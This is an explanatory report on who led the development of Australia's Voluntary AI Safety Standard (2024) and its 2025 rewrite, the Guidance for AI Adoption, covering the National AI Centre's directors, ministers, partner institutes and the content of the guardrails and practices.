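# Who led Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and its 2025 Guidance for AI Adoption

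## The National AI Centre and its first director, 2021 to mid-2024

Australia's federal government has twice published general advice to organisations on using artificial intelligence (AI) safely. The National AI Centre (the Centre), a federal body, issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard (the Standard) on 5 September 2024, when Stela Solar was the Centre's director and Ed Husic was Minister for Industry and Science. An update, the Guidance for AI Adoption (the Guidance), followed on 21 October 2025. Lee Hickin, by then the Centre's executive director, introduces it in a video published with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). Senator Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as minister, as Information Age reported in *Tim Ayres named new industry minister*, and had taken office on 13 May 2025, according to the department's *About Minister Ayres*.

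The Standard consists of ten "guardrails", or areas of recommended conduct, such as testing a system before use, making sure a human can step in, and keeping records. The Guidance condenses them into six practices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) creates no new legal obligations, although existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law still binds anyone who uses AI. The guardrails nevertheless often use the word "must", and the department meant them partly as a preview of binding rules it was considering for high-risk uses.

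The Standard's detailed advice was for deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system to deliver a product or service, or supplies one for that purpose, such as a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on home loans. Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers. In the Guidance, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources widened the audience to include developers, who design, build, test or provide AI models and components.

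### Four levels of leadership

Neither document has an author's name on its cover, and "led" could describe the role of a minister, a senior official, the Centre's director, or an expert who drafted or advised.

A minister authorises a document and takes public responsibility for it, but seldom writes or edits it. Scimex (2024), an Australian science news service, carried the government's announcement of the Standard with quotations from Husic. The quotations are good evidence that he supported the Standard as minister, but no evidence that he wrote or edited any of its guardrails.

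Senior officials answer for the staff's work, and the most senior of them, the department's secretary, accounts for it before Senate committees. That responsibility is broad. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *DISR Estimates Opening Statement* (2024), which the secretary gave three months before the Standard came out, covers batteries, gas, quantum computing, satellites and robotics, and has about one sentence on safe AI.

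The director runs the team that produces the text, and is usually the best candidate for "leader" in the everyday sense. Solar's case rests on more than her job title. When Solar resigned, Husic credited "she and her inspiring team" with developing the country's first AI safety standards, as Brandon How reported in *Gig guide*. But ministers' farewell compliments tend to be generous, and Husic credited her team as well as her.

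In February 2024 Husic announced a group of 12 experts to advise the department on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The group had already met on 2 February, according to ProcessOnline's *Government announces AI expert group* (2024). The Gradient Institute, a research body whose chief executive sat in the group, says in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* that it contributed expertise to both the Standard and the government's paper on binding rules. That could mean anything from extended drafting to brief comments.

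### A centre inside the science agency

The Centre is older than the Labor government that published both documents. The conservative Morrison government announced it in May 2021 as part of its digital economy strategy. According to the announcement in the PM Transcripts archive, the government committed $124.1 million to AI and assigned the Centre to Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Melissa Price, the Minister for Science and Technology, launched the Centre on 14 December 2021.

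The Centre's purpose was commercial. *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists its aims as strengthening Australia's AI capabilities, attracting investment, creating opportunities for business, and helping small and medium-sized firms find the talent and tools they lacked. The wider plan used the phrase "trusted, secure and responsible" AI, and Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, talked at the launch about leading the world in ethical AI. But nobody gave the Centre the job of writing a safety standard until more than two years later.

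It is unclear how much money the Centre had. Sadler, in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*, reported $53.8 million over four years. But seven months earlier, at budget time, SmartCompany's *Federal budget unpacks details of the government's $124 million AI spend* had given the same figure for the Centre and four "AI and Digital Capability Centres" together, as did a later InnovationAus article. The four were to be separate bodies, and the minister offered up to $11 million for each in a release titled *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres* (Price). Subtracting the $44 million leaves roughly $10 million over four years for the National AI Centre. No source publishes that figure, but it seems closer to the truth than $53.8 million. The government ended the capability centres scheme in its May 2023 budget, according to the grants page, *Artificial Intelligence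 and Digital Capability Centres Grants*.

The Centre survived the change of government in May 2022. InnovationAus reported that the AI plan had been slow to roll out, and that Husic, the incoming minister, was still working through it after a spending audit.

### Solar and the Responsible AI Network

Solar had been Microsoft's global director for AI solution sales and strategy, and had worked for the company for three years in Sydney and then seven in Seattle. CSIRO (2021) announced her appointment on the day of the launch. In an interview with Trend (2021) for CSIRO's website the same day, she said she had found early on that she enjoyed explaining technical matters to people without a technical background, and that everything she had done since was based on this. She started in late January 2022, based in Sydney.

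Solar's own description of the Centre is more useful than the official ones. In *Doing AI well* (Solar, 2024), a published talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales, she said the Centre had no researchers, though CSIRO had many elsewhere. Her staff spent their time with companies, finding out how they used AI and where they had difficulty. She advised her audience not to get too attached to the word "responsibly", since other people called the same thing ethics, trustworthiness or safety. She thought companies wanted to do AI well but had trouble working out how.

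Solar listed problems faced by organisations that use AI rather than those that build it. The Centre estimated that between 30 and 40 per cent of employees were using generative AI at work, and that 68 per cent of them were telling nobody. It therefore advised companies to start by writing a policy on generative AI. Solar added, without giving a source, that more than 74 per cent of organisations worldwide did not check their data for quality or bias, and that more than 65 per cent did not check for drift, the gradual movement of data or a model away from the conditions it was built for. The department says the Standard focuses on deployers because they asked for help during the consultation. Solar's outlook may also have influenced that focus, but the department's explanation doesn't establish that it did.

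The Design Institute of Australia's *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note* lists the Centre's first three themes as moving AI from pilot projects to full production, responsible AI, and diversity and inclusion. Solar's work with start-ups included AI Sprint, a three-month competition in which young companies developed prototypes ready to demonstrate. Of the things she built, the Responsible AI Network matters most for the Standard because the Centre later consulted it on the text.

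Husic and the Centre launched the Network on 16 March 2023. It offered businesses guidance, tools, training modules and coaching on law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. It had no binding powers, and its influence came from its nine founding "knowledge partners", which CSIRO named in *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023). Three represented industry: the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia. Two more were Standards Australia, the national standards body, and CEDA, an economic think tank. The other four were Data61, the Ethics Centre, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney.

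Solar argued that the Network was needed because companies had not noticed that rules were coming. InnovationAus' *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve* quotes her as expecting a wave of technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization to "catch the commercial sector by surprise". She said at the launch that many firms already struggled to navigate existing international standards. A plain Australian guide to those standards was an obvious next step. The Standard is roughly such a guide, and it draws on the main international standard for managing AI.

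The Labor government's May 2023 budget included $41.2 million to extend the Centre in support of the Network and to start a programme called AI Adopt, according to a summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. InnovationAus' *AI adoption centres finally unveiled* reports that AI Adopt produced four training centres for small and medium-sized businesses, and that the centres shared $16.3 million and were to take part in the Network.

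### The move into the department

In the May 2024 budget, the government decided to take the Centre out of CSIRO. It announced $39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability. This included $21.6 million over four years from 2024–25 for a "reshaped" Centre and a new AI advisory body, both inside the department, according to Digital Health CRC's *May 2024 Budget Wrap* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* spreads the same $21.6 million over five years. A further $15.7 million over two years was for developing AI policy, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The government later dropped the advisory body, Startup Daily reported in *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

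Technology industry associations called the funding "negligible", at about $8 million a year, in Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*. They may have been too kind, at least about the department's share. The budget statements of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) split the measure into two rows:

| Change in the department's AI spending, 2023–24 to 2027–28 | $ million |
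|---|---|
| Spending on its own operations | +33.1 |
| "Administered" spending, which it manages on the government's behalf | −21.6 |
| Net | +11.5 |

The amount cut from the second row equals the amount announced for the Centre and the advisory body. It looks as though the government paid for the reshaped Centre by moving existing programme money into the department's running costs. But the department did not name the programmes that lost money, so the match could be a coincidence.

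The official reason for the move was "to better connect AI advice from across Australia with government". The same page of the budget statements set out the rest of the government's AI work: a path to mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, stronger existing laws, and an AI safety standard. The department was to coordinate this work, with $8.5 million over two years to build its capacity to do so. The move put the Centre, with its industry contacts, in the same department as the people writing the policy.

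The transfer took effect on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*, and the Network moved with the Centre.

Husic was the responsible minister both before and after the move, because CSIRO belongs to the industry and science portfolio. The management between him and Solar changed. Until June 2024 Solar ran a unit of Data61, which had its own director, inside CSIRO, which had its own chief executive. CSIRO is a corporate entity, legally separate from the department, so a guide published by the Centre there would have been expert advice from a science agency. From July the officials above Solar worked for the department, whose secretary answered to the Senate for both the Centre's work and the proposed binding rules. Anything the Centre published was now the government's own guidance, which made it easier to keep voluntary advice in line with planned law, and presumably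 harder for the Centre to depart from it.

The timing makes it hard to assign credit for the Standard. The government promised it in January 2024, when the Centre was still part of CSIRO, and published it under the department's name about nine weeks after the Centre moved there. Solar was director throughout and left in November 2024.

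## Who wrote the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, January to September 2024

The federal government ordered the Standard on 17 January 2024, in its interim response to a public consultation on safe and responsible AI. The consultation had run from June to August 2023 and drew over 500 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Businesses complained that they found the existing principles, guidelines and frameworks hard to navigate. They thought principles were useful but wanted them turned into practical actions.

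The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) assigned the National AI Centre to work with industry to "draw these frameworks together" and produce a single voluntary source for Australian businesses. The department itself would look into watermarks for AI-generated material and set up a temporary group of experts to advise on binding rules. The Centre was still part of CSIRO, so work on the voluntary and mandatory texts began in separate organisations.

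The order was for a compilation, and the Centre largely delivered one. The Standard's main source was AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the Australian edition of the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Of the Standard's 94 notes, 67 cite it. Other notes refer to the US government's AI risk framework and to procurement guidelines from the UK government and the World Economic Forum. Much of the Standard's substance therefore came from people who had finished their work before the Centre started.

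Husic announced the order the same day. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, he said Australians wanted "stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI" and he wanted safe and responsible thinking "baked in early", from the design stage. His remarks were mostly about high-risk AI, and the Standard was one item in a list of immediate actions.

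### Roundtables, partners and reviewers

InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard* reports that by about March 2024, CSIRO and the Responsible AI Network had held at least a dozen roundtables on the Standard, and CSIRO had teamed up with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The Centre didn't move into the department until July. Much of the consultation, and possibly much of the drafting, therefore took place at CSIRO, although the finished document carries the department's name. Outside reviewers read a draft before August 2024, the date on the cover.

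The best evidence of who wrote the Standard is the acknowledgements page at the back of the document, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 5 September. On it the Centre thanks outside contributors in three groups, according to what they did:

| Contribution | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Helped create and develop the Standard | CSIRO's Data61, Human Technology Institute, Gradient Institute |
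| Gave guidance and input during the consultation, as Network partners | Australian Industry Group, Australian Information Industry Association, Australian Institute of Company Directors, Choice, Committee for Economic Development of Australia, Governance Institute of Australia, the Centre's Responsible AI at Scale Think Tank, Tech Council of Australia, the Ethics Centre, Thinkplace |
| Reviewed the draft | Government bodies: Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, Digital Transformation Agency, eSafety Commissioner, Human Rights Commissioner, National Indigenous Australians Agency, Office for Women. Others: Standards Australia, Diversity Council of Australia, Centre for Inclusive Design, Creative Technologies Research Lab at the University of New South Wales, Kendra Vant |

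The Centre credits the organisations in the top row with "extensive knowledge, experience and expertise" and thanks the others in much weaker terms. It does not specify on the page which partner worked on which guardrail.

All nine founding partners of the Network are among the 24 contributors in the table, including the three that helped create the text. The Centre had been working with those nine since March 2023, ten months before the government asked for a standard. No AI company appears by name, though several trade associations do. The privacy regulator is also missing, although the Standard refers to its work in four notes.

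The Centre thanks only one individual by name, Kendra Vant, and gives no affiliation for her. It does not name Solar or any of its other staff. The department is formally the author, since the Commonwealth owns the copyright and asks anyone who reuses the text to credit the department.

### The people at the three partners

The names of individuals at the partner organisations have to come from other sources, mostly the partners' own websites, where people have some reason to overstate their achievements.

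The evidence is clearest for Data61. Liming Zhu directed its research on software and computational systems from 2015 to 2025, and he lists the Standard among his contributions in CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*. According to his publisher's biography, InformIT's *Liming Zhu*, he also contributed to the Centre's Responsible AI at Scale think tank, which connects him with two rows of the table. His colleague Qinghua Lu mentions contributing to "Australia's AI Safety Standards" in CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*. Her slide presentation *Software Systems Research Group* (Lu, 2025) lists versions one and two of the standards as a project for the department. Her group had about 40 full-time scientists and engineers, and its other work included a catalogue of more than 60 reusable practices for responsible AI and a bank of over 300 questions for assessing risk.

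Lu's slide is the most informative of these sources because it connects the Standard to a particular research team. There is direct evidence that Zhu and Lu both contributed, but neither says which parts they worked on or claims to have drafted a guardrail.

Nicholas Davis, a professor of emerging technology and co-director of the Human Technology Institute, is the most likely contributor from the institute. The institute's *Awareness to Action* lists development of the Standard among the achievements of its AI Corporate Governance Program. A photograph in the University of Technology Sydney's *Staff Spotlight* (2024) shows Davis and Llewellyn Spink, a former commercial litigator, as the program's team two months before the release. The accompanying profile of Spink covers a guide for company directors that he helped to write, but doesn't mention the Standard. Davis and Spink probably took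 part, since they ran the program that did the work, but there is no direct evidence that either of them drafted any of the text.

The institute described its contribution in the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), on the day of the release. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, and Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, supported the institute. Both were already advisory partners of the governance programme, as was the software company Atlassian, and the Minderoo Foundation was the programme's philanthropic partner. The institute did not specify whether the two firms gave money, staff time or advice on the Standard.

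The institute did specify its own "primary focus", which was to give the ten guardrails a human-centred basis. This meant protecting people's safety and rights, upholding diversity, inclusion and fairness, using human-centred design, and making systems that people trust. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* lists the same four elements in the same order in its passage on human-centred AI. The institute may have been summarising the finished document, but it explicitly claimed this part of the work, so it seems reasonable to credit it with writing the passage, or at least with shaping it heavily.

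Edward Santow, the other co-director, is a human rights lawyer and a former Human Rights Commissioner. In the institute's statement, he comments on the proposed law, while Davis comments on the Standard. Santow's position as co-director isn't evidence that he drafted any of the Standard.

Much the same applies to Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute. The institute's announcement mentions him only as a member of the expert group on binding rules, and attributes its input on the Standard to an unnamed "team". The Centre's acknowledgements list Gradient among the three organisations that helped create the text.

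### The Temporary AI Expert Group

The Centre's acknowledgements do not include the experts Husic appointed in February 2024. These experts' terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), cover only "options for mandatory guardrails". Their group was to run until 30 June.

Four of the expert group's 12 members came from organisations that also helped create the Standard, or had close ties to them, according to the list in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). They were Santow, Simpson-Young, CSIRO's chief scientist Bronwyn Fox, and Toby Walsh, a computer scientist with leading roles at Data61 and the University of New South Wales. People might confuse the two efforts because of this overlap.

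The other eight were:

- Aurélie Jacquet, chair of the national AI standards committee
- Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property
- Angus Lang, an intellectual property lawyer
- Simon Lucey, director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning
- Jeannie Paterson, founding co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics
- Nicolas Suzor and Kimberlee Weatherall, both of a national research centre on automated decision-making
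- Peta Wyeth, a researcher in human–computer interaction

Jacquet had a looser connection to the Standard. She was a co-author, with Lu and Zhu, of Data61's catalogue of responsible AI practices.

These overlaps are between organisations, and there is no direct evidence that any of the 12 personally worked on the Standard. Santow and Simpson-Young are the most likely to have done so, but only because they led two of the partners. The group may still have influenced the text indirectly, since most of the voluntary guardrails closely follow the mandatory ones it was advising on. The University of Technology Sydney (2024) reported that when Santow joined the group, he urged the government to give civil society, business and the wider community a chance to contribute.

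### The ten guardrails

In shortened form, the Standard asks organisations to:

1. Establish accountability, including an overall owner for AI use, a strategy and training.
2. Identify and reduce risks through a continuing process.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test AI before using it, and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that humans can control a system or intervene.
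6. Tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
7. Give people affected by AI a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow third parties to check compliance.
10. Engage with stakeholders and evaluate their needs, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

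Some of the guardrails apply to the whole organisation and others to each AI system or use, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*.

On the day it published the Standard, the government also released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. The paper contained a proposed definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails of its own and three options for making them law: adding them to existing regulation as needed, passing framework legislation to adapt existing regulation across the economy, or creating a new AI act. Davis thought the definition would probably cover any system with a legal effect, and gave recruitment software, some facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as examples.

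The department aligned the first nine voluntary guardrails closely with the first nine proposed mandatory ones, so a company that had adopted the Standard would have had less to change if those had become law.

The tenth mandatory guardrail was conformity assessment, a formal check that an AI system meets the requirements, which makes most sense when those requirements are legal. The Standard instead prepares organisations for such checks through its advice on testing, transparency and record keeping, and its own tenth guardrail is stakeholder engagement. The department did not explain why it chose stakeholder engagement as the substitute. Engagement has a practical function in the Standard, because the risk assessment in guardrail 2 starts from information about how a system could affect stakeholders. It also fits the Human Technology Institute's focus on a human-centred approach.

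The Centre wrote detailed advice only for deployers in version one, because they seemed to need help most, and postponed the "more complex" guidance for developers to the next version. In the meantime, it added procurement advice to the guardrails so that deployers could use contracts to make their suppliers follow the guardrails too.

In an article about the two documents, Davis gave an economic argument for helping buyers. Sellers of AI know far more about their products than buyers do, and in the short term they profit from keeping it that way. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it can let bad products drive out good ones. Davis described a company that had asked him about a generative AI service costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Within 15 minutes it emerged that the company had no reliable information about the likely benefit and did not know how its own staff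 were already using generative AI. Davis hoped that if enough businesses adopted the Standard and asked the same questions, vendors would come under pressure to answer them.

### A worked example

The Standard illustrates the guardrails with invented companies. One of them, ManufaxCo, has built SafeZone, a system that uses cameras to monitor factory floors and warns staff about spills, obstructions and people entering unsafe areas. It also accepts spoken commands.

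ManufaxCo starts with a risk assessment (guardrail 2), which raises concerns about reliability, fairness and privacy. Under guardrail 4, it then sets measurable criteria that SafeZone has to meet:

- It must detect more than 90 per cent of hazards.
- Fewer than 30 per cent of its work stoppages may be unnecessary.
- It must raise an alarm if something significantly obstructs a camera for over 20 seconds.
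- It must understand at least 90 per cent of spoken commands across different accents and dialects.

If a test contains 100 real hazards, SafeZone has to detect at least 91. If it detects exactly 91 and each alarm stops work, it can raise at most 38 false alarms, because a 39th would make 30 per cent of the alarms false. A system that misses nine hazards in 100 could still pass, which seems lenient for a safety device, but the numbers are only illustrations.

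In the first tests, SafeZone raises too many false alarms. The developers find that the lighting, camera angles and wall colours in the pilot plant differ from those in the training data, so they obtain new data and test again. Workers from multicultural backgrounds report that the system has trouble understanding them, and ManufaxCo switches to another vendor's voice recognition model. After a period of use, the system fails to recognise new machinery and there are several near misses, so the company retrains it. A separate internal team also assesses the system and recommends better camera positions.

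The example shows why guardrail 4 covers monitoring as well as testing, since SafeZone had met all its criteria before the new machinery arrived. But it's an odd example for a document aimed at deployers, because ManufaxCo built most of the system itself and much of what it does is developers' work.

### The release, the minister and the officials

The 5 September release was later than planned, at least for the mandatory guardrails. In a brief for a Senate hearing in February, the department expected the first results of that work in May. The Standard may have been ready earlier and been held for the proposals paper. Its August cover date is consistent with that, but could equally reflect an ordinary publication delay.

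In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), Husic said the government was acting because Australians wanted protection "if things go off the rails" and because the country needed more people to use AI, which he thought required trust. To support the economic argument, the release cited an estimate from the Tech Council, one of the partners the Centre had consulted, that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030.

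The government was inconsistent about the Standard's purpose. InnovationAus had reported in about March that it would apply to less risky uses of AI. Husic's release described it as guidance for businesses "where their use is high risk", while the document applies to all organisations. The release also promised businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", as if the government had already decided to implement them, but the Standard's disclaimer stated that the publication did not commit the Commonwealth to any particular course of action.

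Husic's documented part, then, was to announce the order, appoint the group advising on binding rules, and release and defend the result.

The senior officials are harder to identify. A witness list that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared for the hearing on 15 February 2024 names Meghan Quinn as secretary, Helen Wilson as the deputy secretary covering technology, and Anthony Murfett as head of the Technology and Digital division. Two general managers, Dan Quinn and Lucas Rutherford, appear under Murfett's division. The list also includes Doug Hilton, chief executive of CSIRO, which still housed the Centre at that point. The list is good evidence of who was in charge when the work began, but it does not establish that Meghan Quinn, Wilson and Murfett still held these posts in September, or that any of them worked on the text.

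### A partner's case for legislation

The Human Technology Institute welcomed the Standard, but Santow thought Australia had been slow to act. He called on the government to commit to introducing legislation "by 2025 at the latest". He also wanted regulators to do more with existing laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection.

Many respondents to the 2023 consultation had taken a similar view. According to the interim response, respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm, but disagreed about what form binding rules should take. Industry groups preferred changes to existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

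Davis put more emphasis on what businesses could do without waiting for the government. But he also cited a finding from the Centre's Responsible AI Index that makes voluntary adoption look difficult. Although 78 per cent of organisations believed they were developing and using AI responsibly, only 29 per cent were applying the practices this requires.

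## New leaders and the rewrite as Guidance for AI Adoption, November 2024 to October 2025

Solar's last day at the Centre was 15 November 2024, ten weeks after the Standard came out, according to How, a reporter at InnovationAus. Husic thanked her and her team for their work on the Standard. Less than a month after leaving, she joined the Australian arm of the consulting firm Accenture as managing partner for data and AI. How reported that she would also lead its work on generative AI and on health and public service.

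The Centre started work on the next version of the Standard in "late 2024", the only date the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives. The work could have begun in Solar's last weeks or in the weeks after she left. One of the main changes was already settled, because the Standard had promised that the next version would cover developers.

### Four months without a named director

Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre* (2025) reports that Husic announced the next director, Lee Hickin, on LinkedIn over the weekend of 15–16 March 2025. No source names an acting head for the four months in between. The gap may have been longer, since no report gives Hickin's start date.

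Niki Strachan was the department's acting general manager for AI governance from May 2024, according to *Niki Strachan*, a profile by IPAA ACT, a public administration institute in Canberra. Her post was in a policy division, and there is no evidence that she ran the Centre.

### Lee Hickin

Like Solar, Hickin came from Microsoft, where he had spent 18 years in two stints, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. He was chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia from 2018 to 2023, then Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead for Asia. He had also advised governments while working in industry. IPAA ACT's *Lee Hickin* describes him as a founding member of the New South Wales AI Assurance Committee and a former board member of AI Verify, a Singaporean scheme for testing AI systems. Husic thought this mix of commercial and policy experience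 made him "an ideal fit".

Information Age raised a concern about Hickin's overlapping roles in New South Wales, though not about both directors having come from Microsoft. While he sat on the state's AI committee, he was also deploying Microsoft technology in state agencies, including Insights, a platform for the NSW Police. The committee warned that Insights could bias investigations against communities that were more likely to appear in its surveillance feeds, and legal academics worried about its use of biometric models. Hickin said at the time that the platform "can speed up the analysis of evidence, accelerating justice". He refused to release or summarise Microsoft's own risk audits of it.

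The same article still called him "a safe pick", because he had encouraged companies to use AI and audited it. He declined to tell the publication whether he supported the government's proposal for binding rules.

Hickin may also have contributed to the Standard. Startup Daily reported that he had previously worked with the Centre "to help formulate an AI safety standard". It did not give a source or say what he did, and the Centre's acknowledgements in the Standard name neither him nor Microsoft. He could have contributed through one of the industry bodies the Centre consulted, but that is a guess.

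### A new minister in May 2025

Husic lost his ministry two months after announcing Hickin's appointment. Labor had just won a federal election, and Information Age attributed his removal to "factional power plays" within the party. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named Ayres to replace Husic on 12 May, and Ayres took office the next day. Ayres was therefore the minister for roughly the second half of the rewrite.

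Albanese also made Andrew Charlton, a second-term MP with experience in the technology sector, Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. InnovationAus' *Tim Ayres named Industry minister in new-look Cabinet* describes the post as newly created and Charlton as Ayres's deputy. The title doesn't mention AI, but no other assistant minister's role was more closely related to it.

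There is no direct evidence that either man shaped the Guidance. Husic had publicly launched the Standard with a statement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the Guidance in October 2025 with a video of Hickin and did not quote a minister.

Meghan Quinn was the department's secretary in February 2024 and still held the post in February 2026, according to Parliament of Australia's *Industry, Science, and Resources*, so she was very probably secretary in October 2025. The officials below her are harder to identify. A June 2026 witness list from the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026) names Brett Szmajda as Hickin's deputy and Jessica Foote as acting head of the Technology and Digital Policy division, but either could have started after the guidance was released more than seven months earlier.

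### How the Centre made the Guidance

In a section called "How we developed the guidance", the Centre describes a long consultation during 2024–25 about extending the Standard to developers. Technical experts and people in companies already advanced in AI valued the Standard as a framework to compare their own procedures against. Most of the industry wanted something shorter and easier to act on, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. Participants also asked for more help with buying AI systems and labelling AI-generated content, for example by watermarking.

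Over 160 organisations took part in the consultations on the more detailed version, according to the National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements*, but the Centre does not list them. In the Standard, it had named 24 contributors and grouped them by what they did, so the second consultation was apparently much larger, but its participants are harder to identify.

Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute, the three organisations that helped create the Standard, also contributed to the Guidance. The Centre thanks them in the same words it used in 2024. It does not name any individuals or the other 2024 partners and reviewers, who may have been among the 160.

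The Gradient Institute had the clearest role. The Centre states that the institute developed the shorter version and its templates "with the National AI Centre", a more definite statement of authorship than exists for any part of the Standard. The institute calls itself a co-developer in its *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). There, its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, writes that the Guidance turns principles into "clear, implementable practice", but he does not say who at the institute drafted the Guidance.

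Data61's Privacy Technology Group says in CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC) on the development* that it led the work on sections 4.2 and 4.4. Section 4.2 covers transparency and explainability, and one of its clauses deals with the unexpected and hard-to-explain behaviour of general-purpose AI, which the group describes as a particular concern. Section 4.4, on AI-generated content, is a single sentence referring readers to separate guidance that was still "forthcoming". An earlier draft of the section was probably longer, since the department's conversion table refers to four clauses in it. The group's work on AI-generated content may have gone into the separate guidance instead.

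A second Data61 team probably contributed too. Qinghua Lu's slides mention a version two, and the Centre cites "Qinghua et al.", apparently Lu and colleagues, as a source for its definitions of generative AI and responsible AI.

The Human Technology Institute's role is less clear, but the Guidance keeps, in the same order, the four-part explanation of a human-centred approach that the institute probably wrote or shaped for the Standard.

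### Hickin's reasons for the change

Hickin told Place (2025), a journalist at Community Directors, that the rewrite responded to requests from industry for "more than principles". He said companies needed practical tools to "unlock the economic benefit of AI", and he thought templates would help organisations act on the advice as well as understand the theory behind it. He also wanted to reach small organisations just starting out and larger ones that needed more advanced governance.

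Businesses had made almost the same complaint in 2023, when they asked the government to turn its principles into practical actions. The Standard was meant to do this, but the Centre's account of its consultation suggests that it was practical mainly for people who already knew the subject.

The Centre also cites its 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey of organisations, as evidence that smaller businesses needed help. The Centre reports that 78 per cent of organisations endorse responsible AI but only 29 per cent practise it, the same figures Davis had quoted from the index a year earlier. The figures may not have changed, or the Centre may have reused the old ones. The finding that confidence in responsible AI fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees better supports Hickin's argument.

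### Six practices in two versions

The Guidance, which the Centre also calls "AI6", asks organisations to:

1. Decide who is accountable for AI, across the organisation and its suppliers.
2. Understand AI's effects on people, plan for them, and let those people complain.
3. Measure and manage risks with a process designed for AI.
4. Share essential information, including when and how people are dealing with AI.
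5. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
6. Maintain human control, with the ability to override a system or shut it down.

The shorter version, Foundations, is for organisations in the early stages of using AI. It has 30 actions, of which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources marks 13 as "getting started" and 17 as "next steps". A small company would begin by choosing a senior person to be responsible for AI governance, writing an AI policy, and listing its AI systems in a register. It could leave independent testing and a full governance framework until later. The department supplies templates for the policy and the register, and a screening tool for deciding which uses of AI need more attention.

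Implementation practices is the longer version, for governance professionals and technical experts. It has the same six headings but 74 numbered clauses, and it is the real successor to the Standard's text. The department marks clauses that are particularly relevant to developers or deployers, and the rest apply to both.

### Where the ten guardrails went

Implementation practices ends with a conversion table from each clause of the Standard to its place in the new text. Grouping those clauses by guardrail gives the following result, with one obvious numbering error corrected:

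| Guardrail in the Standard | Practice that took most of it | Other practices that took some |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 1. Accountability | 2, 6 |
| 2. Risk management | 3. Risks | 2, 4 |
| 3. Data and security | 5. Testing and monitoring | 3 |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 5. Testing and monitoring | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5. Human control | 1. Accountability | 5 |
| 6. Informing end-users | 4. Information | 3 |
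| 7. Challenging AI use or results | 2. Impacts | 1, 4 |
| 8. Supply chain transparency | 4. Information | 1 |
| 9. Records | 4. Information | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 10. Stakeholder engagement | 2. Impacts | 3, 4, 5 |

Human control is one area where the Guidance is more demanding than the Standard. None of the eight clauses in the Standard's guardrail 5 went into the Guidance's practice 6, although both are about human control. Most of those clauses concerned who was accountable for a system and how well trained those people were, so the Centre put them under accountability. Most of practice 6 is new, and the rest comes from only two of the Standard's clauses. It includes a section on retiring an AI system, which covers who decides, what else depends on the system, and how to keep critical functions running.

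The conversion table is unreliable. Eight of its rows refer only to clauses that do not exist in the published Guidance, such as 2.4.2 and 4.5.1. Two more refer to an introductory passage on record keeping that is also missing. Other references swap the sections on training and supply chains. The most likely explanation is that the Centre compiled the table from an earlier draft and then reorganised the text. A July 2026 copy from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has the same errors. They matter most to companies that had already built their procedures around the Standard.

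### Challenging an AI decision

The rewrite kept Guardrail 7's recommendation that organisations give people a way to challenge AI decisions. If a bank uses an AI system to decide on home loans and turns someone down, both documents recommend that the bank provide a way to challenge the decision, though neither gives the applicant a legal right to do so.

Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' original guardrail, the bank had five things to do:

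- let people find out how and why it used AI, and raise concerns
- build these challenges into its process for managing risk
- set up a way to receive complaints and reply to them, including for people with accessibility needs
- put someone in charge of complaints
- review the complaints across the whole organisation

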